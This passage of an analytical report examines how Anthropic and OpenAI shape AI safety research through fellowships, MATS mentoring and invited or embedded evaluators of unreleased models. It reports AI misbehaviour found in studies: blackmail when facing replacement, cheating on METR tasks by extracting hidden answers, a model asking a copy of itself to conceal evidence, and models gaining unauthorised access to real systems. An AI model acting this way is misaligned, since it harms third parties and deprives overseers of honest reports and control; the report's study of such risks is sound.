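The Forum plans to spend what remains of the AI Safety Fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent bottlenecks, so the companies' own association will decide which ones are urgent. It may be narrowing the topics only because less money is left. Comparing its future calls for proposals with those from Meridian's time could show whether the topics have also moved closer to what its members need.

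## Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has run a fellowship programme since early 2025, and OpenAI's Safety Fellowship began in September 2026. Fellowships at AI companies give researchers a living allowance, a computing budget and a supervisor who works for the company, so the company can influence the research from week to week. A grant, by contrast, usually leaves researchers where they are, working on a plan they wrote themselves.

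### From a small pilot to five tracks

In December 2024, Anthropic announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. Over the previous year, it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators and concluded that supporting people with technical skills, even newcomers, could speed up work on "our AI safety priorities". The programme therefore aimed both to train researchers and to get more of Anthropic's preferred research done. The company mainly wanted mid-career professionals, who would work full-time without becoming employees. It hoped each fellow would finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

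More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship. Placements last four months, and Anthropic starts several groups a year. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and a track for economics, society and policy. In January 2026, Anthropic was still presenting the whole programme as a way to speed up AI safety research.

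It isn't clear whether the 200 include fellows on every track. A fellow who spends four months making models run faster probably isn't doing safety research, so the total may overstate how many safety researchers the programme has trained.

### How a fellow gets a topic

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Projects have to fit the company's research priorities, which it currently lists as scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, model organisms, interpretability, AI security, AI control and model welfare. AI control means limiting the harm a system could do even if it tried to misbehave, and model welfare concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration.

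Suppose a fellow arrives hoping to study why chatbots agree with users who are wrong. No mentor pitches that topic, and the closest project is about models that learn to please the program that grades them. The fellow picks it, persuades the mentor to add an experiment with mistaken users, and four months later publishes a paper mostly about grading. The fellow chose freely among the pitches and helped shape the project, yet the topic moved a long way towards the mentor's interests. Another fellow who had always wanted to study grading might have written much the same paper.

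Anthropic could tell these two fellows apart by asking all fellows to write down their preferred project after admission but before the pitches. With their places already secured, they would have less reason than applicants to flatter the company. Comparing those plans with the finished work would give the first direct measure of how much mentors steer fellows.

It makes sense for mentors to propose the projects, because beginners can't easily judge which questions they could answer in four months, and a mentor may already have tried something similar. The placement is also shorter than the six-month pilot, so a fellow who spent four weeks looking for a topic would now use nearly a quarter of it, up from about 15 per cent.

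Pranjal Garg, who has applied for many research posts in AI safety, collected the projects on offer at four fellowships that AI companies don't run. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". On this view, a mentor who pitches a project is betting that the subject will matter by the time the fellow has learned how to study it. The choice of mentors therefore matters to the whole field, because fellows spend the early part of their careers on their mentors' bets.

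The same arrangement applies even to very experienced people. In late 2026 Anthropic invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It wrote that AI research increasingly depends on people who can set an agenda and pick worthwhile problems, and that senior people are often very good at this. Yet residents will work on problems "outlined by Anthropic researchers". A physicist who has never trained a language model needs somewhere to start and may set an independent agenda later, but Anthropic is still making the first choice of problem for people it is recruiting for their judgement about what to study.

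### Published work and jobs at Anthropic

In a January 2026 advert, Anthropic reported that over 80 per cent of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. Its early figure for fellows who joined the company was over 40 per cent. By November 2026, Anthropic reported that over 65 per cent had published work and over 35 per cent had joined full-time. The later figures are lower, but the two sets may not be comparable.

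The figures may describe different people. Rumage attributes the 80 per cent to the first cohort alone, although Anthropic's advert referred to previous cohorts. The November figures appear to cover everyone who has taken part. The measures also differ, because fellows can produce papers without publishing them and publish work other than papers. Anthropic's examples of published work include Petri, a tool for auditing models.

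Recent fellows have also had less time to publish or find a job. Suppose that 80 per cent of every cohort eventually publish, but only some months after they finish. If a fifth of all fellows have only just finished, the share with published work will be 64 per cent (80 per cent of the remaining four-fifths), even though the eventual rate hasn't changed. A growing programme always has many recent fellows, so its current figures will tend to understate its eventual results.

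Rumage also reports that 25 to 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received a job offer from Anthropic. This is a third measure, since people can turn offers down.

Whichever figures one uses, the programme is so selective that its results are weak evidence of the mentoring's value. Many of the people Anthropic picks would probably have published something good anyway. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, repeats an estimate from an online guide that Anthropic accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants, though this figure is second-hand.

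### Three projects that outsiders can build on

Fellows on the safety track mostly use open models and public APIs, according to Anthropic's January 2026 advert. This limits what they can study, but in principle it lets outsiders repeat their work without asking Anthropic. Three of the best-known projects differ in how easily outsiders can repeat them.

The first is the discovery of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. The researchers had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference. Misalignment spread in the same way, despite rigorous filtering of the data.

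The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same trained network, or base model. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights, which affect only a student that starts from similar weights. If the numbers instead contained a code that any model could read, a student built on a different network should also have picked up the preference.

The result matters because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. They can remove text that recommends violence, but nobody looking at a list of numbers would know what to remove. The finding also suggests that, as a precaution, developers could generate the data with a model from a different family.

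Anyone who can train a small open model can repeat the basic experiment. A careful researcher would add two student models as controls. One would be trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher model, to check that numbers in general don't produce a preference for owls, and the other would be built on a different network. The experiment requires fine-tuning, so API credits from Anthropic wouldn't pay for it, but a modest university computer might be enough.

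The second project tested models in simulated offices, where they could send emails and read sensitive information without anyone's approval. Models facing replacement or a conflict of goals sometimes resorted to blackmail. The tests show that these models could choose a harmful act under pressure, but not how often a model would do so in a real office, where the situation would be less dramatic and there would usually be other options.

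Outsiders could investigate that by giving the models a harmless alternative, such as asking a manager to reconsider, or by making the threat of replacement vaguer. They would only need to write new scenarios and send them to the models through an API. Repeating the full comparison of 16 models is harder because it requires accounts with several companies. Companies will also retire the original models, and researchers will then be able to test the idea only on their successors.

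The third project gave outsiders software as well as a finding. Fellows developed and released a way to draw attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model took internally to reach an output. A researcher can mark up the graph, form a hypothesis and test it by changing the strength of a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that often corresponds to a concept. For example, if a graph suggested that a model might have reached the answer "Paris" by way of "France", the researcher could turn down the feature for France and see whether the answer changed.

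This project may influence what outsiders study more than the other two do. Its free software makes one method much easier to use than the alternatives, and that method can answer many questions, whereas a published finding only gives outsiders a question to study. A doctoral student who might have built a different method could reasonably use the one that already works. The software also works only on certain models, so it may influence which models people study. These effects can reach researchers who never applied to Anthropic and would not appear in its figures. It would be useful to find independent papers that use the software and check which methods those researchers had used before.

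Interpretability also benefits more from fellowships than from credits, because fellows can spend their computing budgets on running open models.

### A fellow's method in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic has used some of the fellows' work in its own systems. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks by blocking a whole class of attacks using only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that could be more dangerous if misused.

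This is a real achievement for someone who was not an employee, and it made a widely used product safer. It also helps explain why a company would pay for fellowships in adversarial robustness. Better safeguards let Anthropic release a more capable model with less risk, which also benefits the company commercially. It would gain much less from a fellow who studied whether anyone should release such a model.

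Useful research can still be uncomfortable for the industry. Anthropic fellows working on security built AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money automatically. The agents also discovered two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, concludes from this that profitable attacks by autonomous AI are now technically feasible. The company's interests seem to limit what its fellows study more than what they conclude.

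### OpenAI's first fellows

OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. In April 2026 OpenAI named seven priority areas:

- safety evaluation
- ethics
- robustness
- scalable mitigations (safeguards that can keep up as systems grow)
- privacy-preserving safety methods
- agentic oversight (supervising AI agents)
- high-severity misuse domains

OpenAI's list of subjects includes ethics and privacy, which makes it broader in some respects than Anthropic's list for its safety fellows, and OpenAI added that other subjects were possible. OpenAI also welcomes researchers in social science and human-computer interaction. Anthropic says its successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative backgrounds".

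The selection process may still favour technical people. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports that OpenAI preferred applicants who could program in Python, and that those who passed the first stage took technical tests and had interviews with mentors. An anthropologist with a good research idea might do badly in the tests. The mix of disciplines among the fellows will be better evidence of openness to non-technical applicants than the announcement.

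As of early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a list of the fellows or their projects. The fellows have until February to finish, so it is too soon to judge their results. But a list would already be useful, because readers could later compare it with the finished work to see which projects changed direction.

Fellows receive API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can study how a released model behaves but not how OpenAI decides that a new one is ready for release. This restriction matters to a criticism the programme drew on the day OpenAI announced it.

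The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) says OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team and a team that prepared for highly capable AI. OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that February. According to the article, the fellowship pays outsiders to work on safety "at arm's length from the company" and does not rebuild OpenAI's internal safety work. The article asks whether the fellowship could be a meaningful substitute for that work.

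The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. A programme with mentors, office space and an application form takes more than a few hours to prepare, although the company could have chosen which day to announce it. OpenAI also still employs safety researchers, some of whom supervise fellows elsewhere. The criticism is stronger when applied to access. Five months of outside research can't replace a permanent team that examines unreleased models and argues with the people building them.

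### What a fellowship pays for

Rumage reports that Anthropic's stipend is $3,850 a week, and Exame reports the same amount for OpenAI's. Both companies also offer around $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that is about $60,000, sixty times the usual $1,000 award of API credits.

The difference changes which experiments are possible. At $5 for an agent run on Claude Opus 5.5, $60,000 pays for 12,000 runs, compared with 200 for a $1,000 credit award. In the comparison between watched and unwatched agents, a credit award was usually too small to reveal a rise in misbehaviour from 10 to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the researcher would need about 700 runs in each condition. These would cost $7,000 in total, which is seven credit awards but less than half of a fellow's monthly computing budget.

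The companies also pay fellows much more than two nonprofit programmes in the same field, Astra and MATS. Astra is a fellowship run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California. MATS places newcomers with experienced mentors. The table converts the companies' weekly stipends into monthly amounts.

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|---|
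| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | About $16,700 | About $15,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | About $16,700 | Up to $15,000 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | About $15,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 |

An empirical researcher at Astra can run similar experiments to a fellow at Anthropic, but earns about half as much. That difference may be decisive for someone with children or a mortgage. It gives applicants a reason to choose the companies' topics even when they prefer a nonprofit's project.

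An Anthropic fellow receives about $125,000 in stipend and computing over four months. The student fellowships among OpenAI's Fast Grants were worth $150,000 for a year. A well-funded laboratory can ignore $1,000 in credits, but few people early in their careers would refuse a fellowship because they slightly preferred another topic. Fellowships can therefore influence what their recipients study much more than credits can, though they admit far fewer people than a credit scheme could.

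### Constellation and MATS

OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation, and applicants send questions to a Constellation email address. Constellation calls itself an independent research centre and brings together people from nonprofits, universities, companies and government. Its former participants have joined METR, Redwood Research and the British and American government safety institutes, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

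Constellation says more than 300 people visit the centre each week. An OpenAI fellow who works there can show a draft to someone at another organisation over lunch, which would be harder in OpenAI's own offices. Many of the people fellows meet there, however, will have come through similar programmes. Fellows who work remotely miss most of these opportunities for outside advice.

MATS is larger, placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its admissions. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Its mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Company researchers can therefore influence newcomers' research topics through a programme their employers don't run.

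MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* provisionally lists 18 mentors from OpenAI. Most fellows in this group will work on something that fits a mentor's "ongoing research", and an overlap with one or two mentors' interests counts for more than a broad interest in safety. These criteria openly favour applicants who already work on a mentor's problem over equally able ones who would bring a new problem.

The OpenAI group's subjects also overlap with the company's product needs. One possible project is to build a program that decides whether to grant a coding agent's requests for extra permissions. Another is to test the checks that stop people from opening throwaway accounts to misuse a model. These are worthwhile safety problems, and OpenAI would have to solve them anyway. The list also includes conceptual work on the concentration of power, which is one of the few openings in these programmes for a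 political theorist to study a political question. For this work, MATS wants strong writing and analysis rather than experience with machine learning.

Applicants may start adapting their interests before a programme admits them. At MATS, they either propose a project to a mentor while applying or discuss one after acceptance. The blogger yeedrag spent 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on the parts written for particular mentors, and didn't get a place (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). Someone who spends that long on several mentors' problems may well keep thinking about them after a rejection. yeedrag also recommends reusing polished answers from the MATS form, since most other fellowship applications have similar questions. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a popular programme could influence many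 more people than it admits.

People often move between roles and organisations in these programmes. Henry Sleight expanded the MATS programme in London, where he worked closely with its mentors from Anthropic. According to Constellation, he also took its Astra fellowship under Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and then joined Constellation's staff. Tomek Korbak, one of OpenAI's mentors at MATS, previously worked at Anthropic and at UK AISI. Such moves spread skills quickly through a young field. They may also lead a company, a nonprofit and a government institute to choose similar projects, because the people choosing them learned from one another.

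MATS does offer some places to researchers with their own plans. Its residency, as Larkin describes it, lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and sets no fixed limit on computing. Residents pursue their own agendas with a high degree of independence and can consult advisers from companies and governments. But the residency takes up to 30 people a year, while three ordinary cohorts of 120 each would take 360. Most people who enter the field through MATS will therefore begin with a project that a mentor has at least approved.

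### Faster training for newcomers

The strongest argument for mentored entry is that people learn quickly. Gabriel Wu, a former participant in a Constellation programme, says in a testimonial on the centre's website that it was "probably" the four weeks in which he "learned the most about any topic". He now works at OpenAI and mentors for it at MATS, so he can pass on what he learned. Constellation naturally chose to publish a testimonial from an enthusiastic participant, and Wu may well have entered the field without the programme, since he had directed a student AI safety group at Harvard. But his claim is about how fast he learned, and it is easy to believe. In five minutes, a good mentor can tell a beginner that an experiment will fail, which the beginner might otherwise need a month to find out.

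Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, calls Anthropic's programme "an exceptional opportunity to join AI safety research". He works for the company that runs it, but fellows do get things a newcomer would struggle to arrange alone: an experienced collaborator, enough money to run large experiments, and a realistic chance of publishing within months.

The formal requirements are also low. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* tells engineering students that they don't need a doctorate, previous experience in machine learning or a published paper, and that the main technical requirement is strong Python programming. This could help the capable person between jobs who can't apply for OpenAI's credits without an institution. But Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Rumage notes that relevant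 work experience improves an applicant's chances.

Without the fellowship, some of these people would have stayed in ordinary software jobs and done no safety research. Steering them towards Anthropic's problems adds researchers to the field without taking any away from other subjects.

### Narrower questions and company careers

The industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe could narrow a field even if every fellow is happy and every paper is sound, especially once former fellows become the mentors who choose the next group. Chesterman and Loy's concern about neglected harms, such as bias in systems already in use, also applies here. Bias does not appear on Anthropic's list for safety fellows or the OpenAI group's list at MATS, although OpenAI's own fellowship could cover it under ethics.

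A programme can recruit from more disciplines while keeping its subject narrow, as Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role shows. The role invites philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy experts to spend four months at the company designing tests and training environments for Claude in their own fields. It pays $100,000 to $167,000, compared with a stipend of about $65,000 for a safety fellow over the same period.

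These experts will have more authority than most newcomers to the companies' programmes. A philosopher who writes the test decides, at least at first, what counts as good reasoning about a moral problem. Anthropic also asks fellows to identify open problems in their fields and to assess Claude's weaknesses. But the work is still about what Claude can do. A philosopher of law might think it more important to ask whether courts should use such a system at all, which a test of how well Claude reasons about cases would not answer.

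Their work may also become part of the product. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that an earlier group of more than 20 scientists produced datasets and tests that now inform Claude's training. Anthropic isn't misleading anyone, since it doesn't present this as independent safety research. But a philosopher would earn at least 50 per cent more for helping Claude reason well than for doing safety research. The higher pay partly reflects qualifications, since applicants need a finished or nearly finished doctorate, or equivalent research experience.

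The effect of fellows joining Anthropic is harder to judge, because the percentage who join doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. If 40 per cent join, safety research may have gained people who used to be programmers at banks, or universities may have lost doctoral students who would have become professors, supervised students and criticised the companies from outside. Anthropic says it has also helped many more fellows to work on safety at other organisations, but it doesn't give a number.

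The prospect of a job may influence fellows even if they are never hired. A fellow who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to choose a project that the company's staff will admire, and perhaps to avoid one that would embarrass them. The blackmail experiments suggest that criticising models is acceptable, and it may even impress an employer that studies the same dangers. Studying how Anthropic treats its staff or lobbies governments would test a fellow's independence more.

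People outside the companies have started to collect evidence on these careers. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* presents a dataset of more than 600 former fellows from across the field and suggests using it to find out which fellowships lead to jobs at particular companies. Answering that question mostly requires counting, but it is much harder to work out what the fellows would have done without a fellowship, because the dataset covers only people who got places.

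MATS could help fill that gap. Until summer 2026, each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants, but MATS now reviews applications centrally. If it scores everyone on the same scale, researchers could compare people who just missed a place with people who just got one, as OpenAI's grant records would also allow.

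## Testing unreleased models by invitation

OpenAI's fellows work without access to its internal systems, and researchers with API credits can test only models that are already released. But AI companies invite a few outside organisations to test models before release. In 2026 some of these organisations also began working inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

Invitations matter more now that companies keep some capabilities from the public. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra its first model to cross its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, and would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had said around April that it would not publicly release its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns.

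Anthropic's released models have filters that block prohibited cyber activity, while its invited cyber evaluators get versions with weaker safeguards, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A researcher with access only to the public model can measure how well the filters work, but can't test what the model could do without them.

### What each level of access can answer

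Charnock and colleagues separate what evaluators can do with a model from what the company tells them about it. The table covers both, as well as internal documents and staff interviews, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for audits of whole companies.

| Access | What evaluators get | A question they can try to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies from the unreleased model, and sometimes from a version that never refuses | Could the model help with a dangerous task if its safeguards failed? |
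| Black-box with raw reasoning | The text the model writes while working out its answer | Did it fail a task because it lacked the ability or because it declined? |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities, and sometimes fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data | How likely is a rare but dangerous reply? |
| White-box | The model's activations and the means to alter them | Is the model deliberately doing badly on a test? |
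| Training and testing details | Descriptions of the training data, and the company's own test results | Did the model behave well, or had it seen the test before? |
| Internal documents and staff | Unredacted risk reports, incident records and interviews | Does the company's evidence support its claims about safety? |

Word probabilities help most with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous three-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can look up the probability the model gives each word in turn, without waiting for the answer to appear. If these are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, multiplying them gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This works only for answers the evaluator has already thought of, and the model could express the same information in many other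 words.

White-box access could help evaluators detect models that deliberately do badly on tests. Such a model may give the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability, but its activations may differ. The evidence for this comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. They thought grey-box access was "clearly within reach" for the companies.

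Outsiders who can read internal documents can check the company's reasoning as well as the model. METR (2026), for example, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, so it could consider evidence the public never saw.

### A week or a month

Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so short access periods favour established tests over new questions.

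The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets higher expectations for the companies that sign it. Charnock and colleagues interpret it to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. They think this means, at minimum, black-box access that includes the model's raw reasoning and versions with few safeguards, plus substantial information about the safeguards. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

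Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. Company staff must oversee the evaluators for longer, the launch may be delayed, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

*Frontier AI Auditing* finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They usually set the terms in a separate confidential contract for each evaluation, so an evaluator often can't tell whether a rival got better ones.

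### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that is unusually open about the terms of METR's access. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its coding software. METR did not report how long it had to do the assessment.

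METR focused more on what the model could do than on how well it behaved, because it thinks capability is currently the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. It used its own software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model cheated too often for the measurement to work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts. Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts,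 the rate is 40 per cent, but it is based on only five tasks.

METR's actual estimates differed even more:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The main conclusion of this outside assessment therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own figures and used a threshold OpenAI had defined.

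METR could conclude less about alignment. OpenAI had told it about incidents of misbehaviour, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch more serious tendencies. But if a later model seemed to behave better, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test could not settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

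OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the assessment as "robust formal oversight".

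### Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests

A company can also suspend outside testing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left open to the internet. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks", as quoted by Reuters, and had resumed them by 31 August.

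Anthropic had a good reason to pause, since its models had got into other organisations' systems. But evaluators halfway through a study of an unreleased Claude model couldn't get it anywhere else, so they couldn't carry on as they could have with an open model. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations only briefly, so for part of the summer it could apparently test its new models for cyber risks when outsiders couldn't.

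Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. They must keep test environments off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also check that each task is solvable, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and run a monitor that ends the test if the model crosses those limits. Anthropic says it follows the same rules.

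These precautions are sensible, but they take engineering work that a large organisation can manage more easily than two academics can. They also give Anthropic some influence over experiments. For example, an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model on the live internet has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

The incidents also strengthened the case for outside testing. In a later analysis, Anthropic admitted that its own auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

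### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

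OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept the devices they used on its premises. It received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

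That summer, three outside researchers also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

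Anthropic came closest to its September pledge. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

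OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of their terms. The table shows what the two companies had announced by December.

| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
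| Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with terms still undecided in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
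| Transluce, a research laboratory | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

These arrangements go well beyond what METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will receive source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. METR will be able to examine versions of a model from different points in training, along with records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This could fill part of the gap METR described in June. Goodfire's work also involves looking inside a closed company's models, which Charnock and colleagues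 described in January as untried.

OpenAI still gives outside assessors less access than its employees have. thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves who is on the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects those staff.

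### Secrecy and publication

As evaluators get deeper access, they learn more that they can't publish. Suppose one discovers that training on a particular dataset had led a model to deceive people. Other researchers would want to see the data and repeat the experiment on an open model, but the company may regard the data as a trade secret. The evaluator could then warn the public that the risk is serious but couldn't show why.

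The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since evaluators may work for several competitors. One measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes such comparison as one of the main benefits of outside review. METR's less restrictive solution is to have its team at Anthropic work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

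METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how an evaluator can tell readers whether the evidence it withholds matters to its conclusions. For four weeks, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR gave each company a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but allowed it no editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this against the redacted evidence.

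Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar safeguard. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

### Money and the next invitation

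Bak-Coleman warns that evaluators who hope for another invitation may be lenient. The best evidence against this worry comes from METR. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet.

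This is encouraging, but METR is well known and would be hard to replace. A new group with one client may be less willing to publish a harsh review. If a company quietly stopped inviting a critic, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak (one of OpenAI's mentors at MATS), told CNBC they believed the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

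Anthropic has set four requirements for its evaluators: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Faculty is hard to reconcile with this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it would still have a commercial reason to keep its partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

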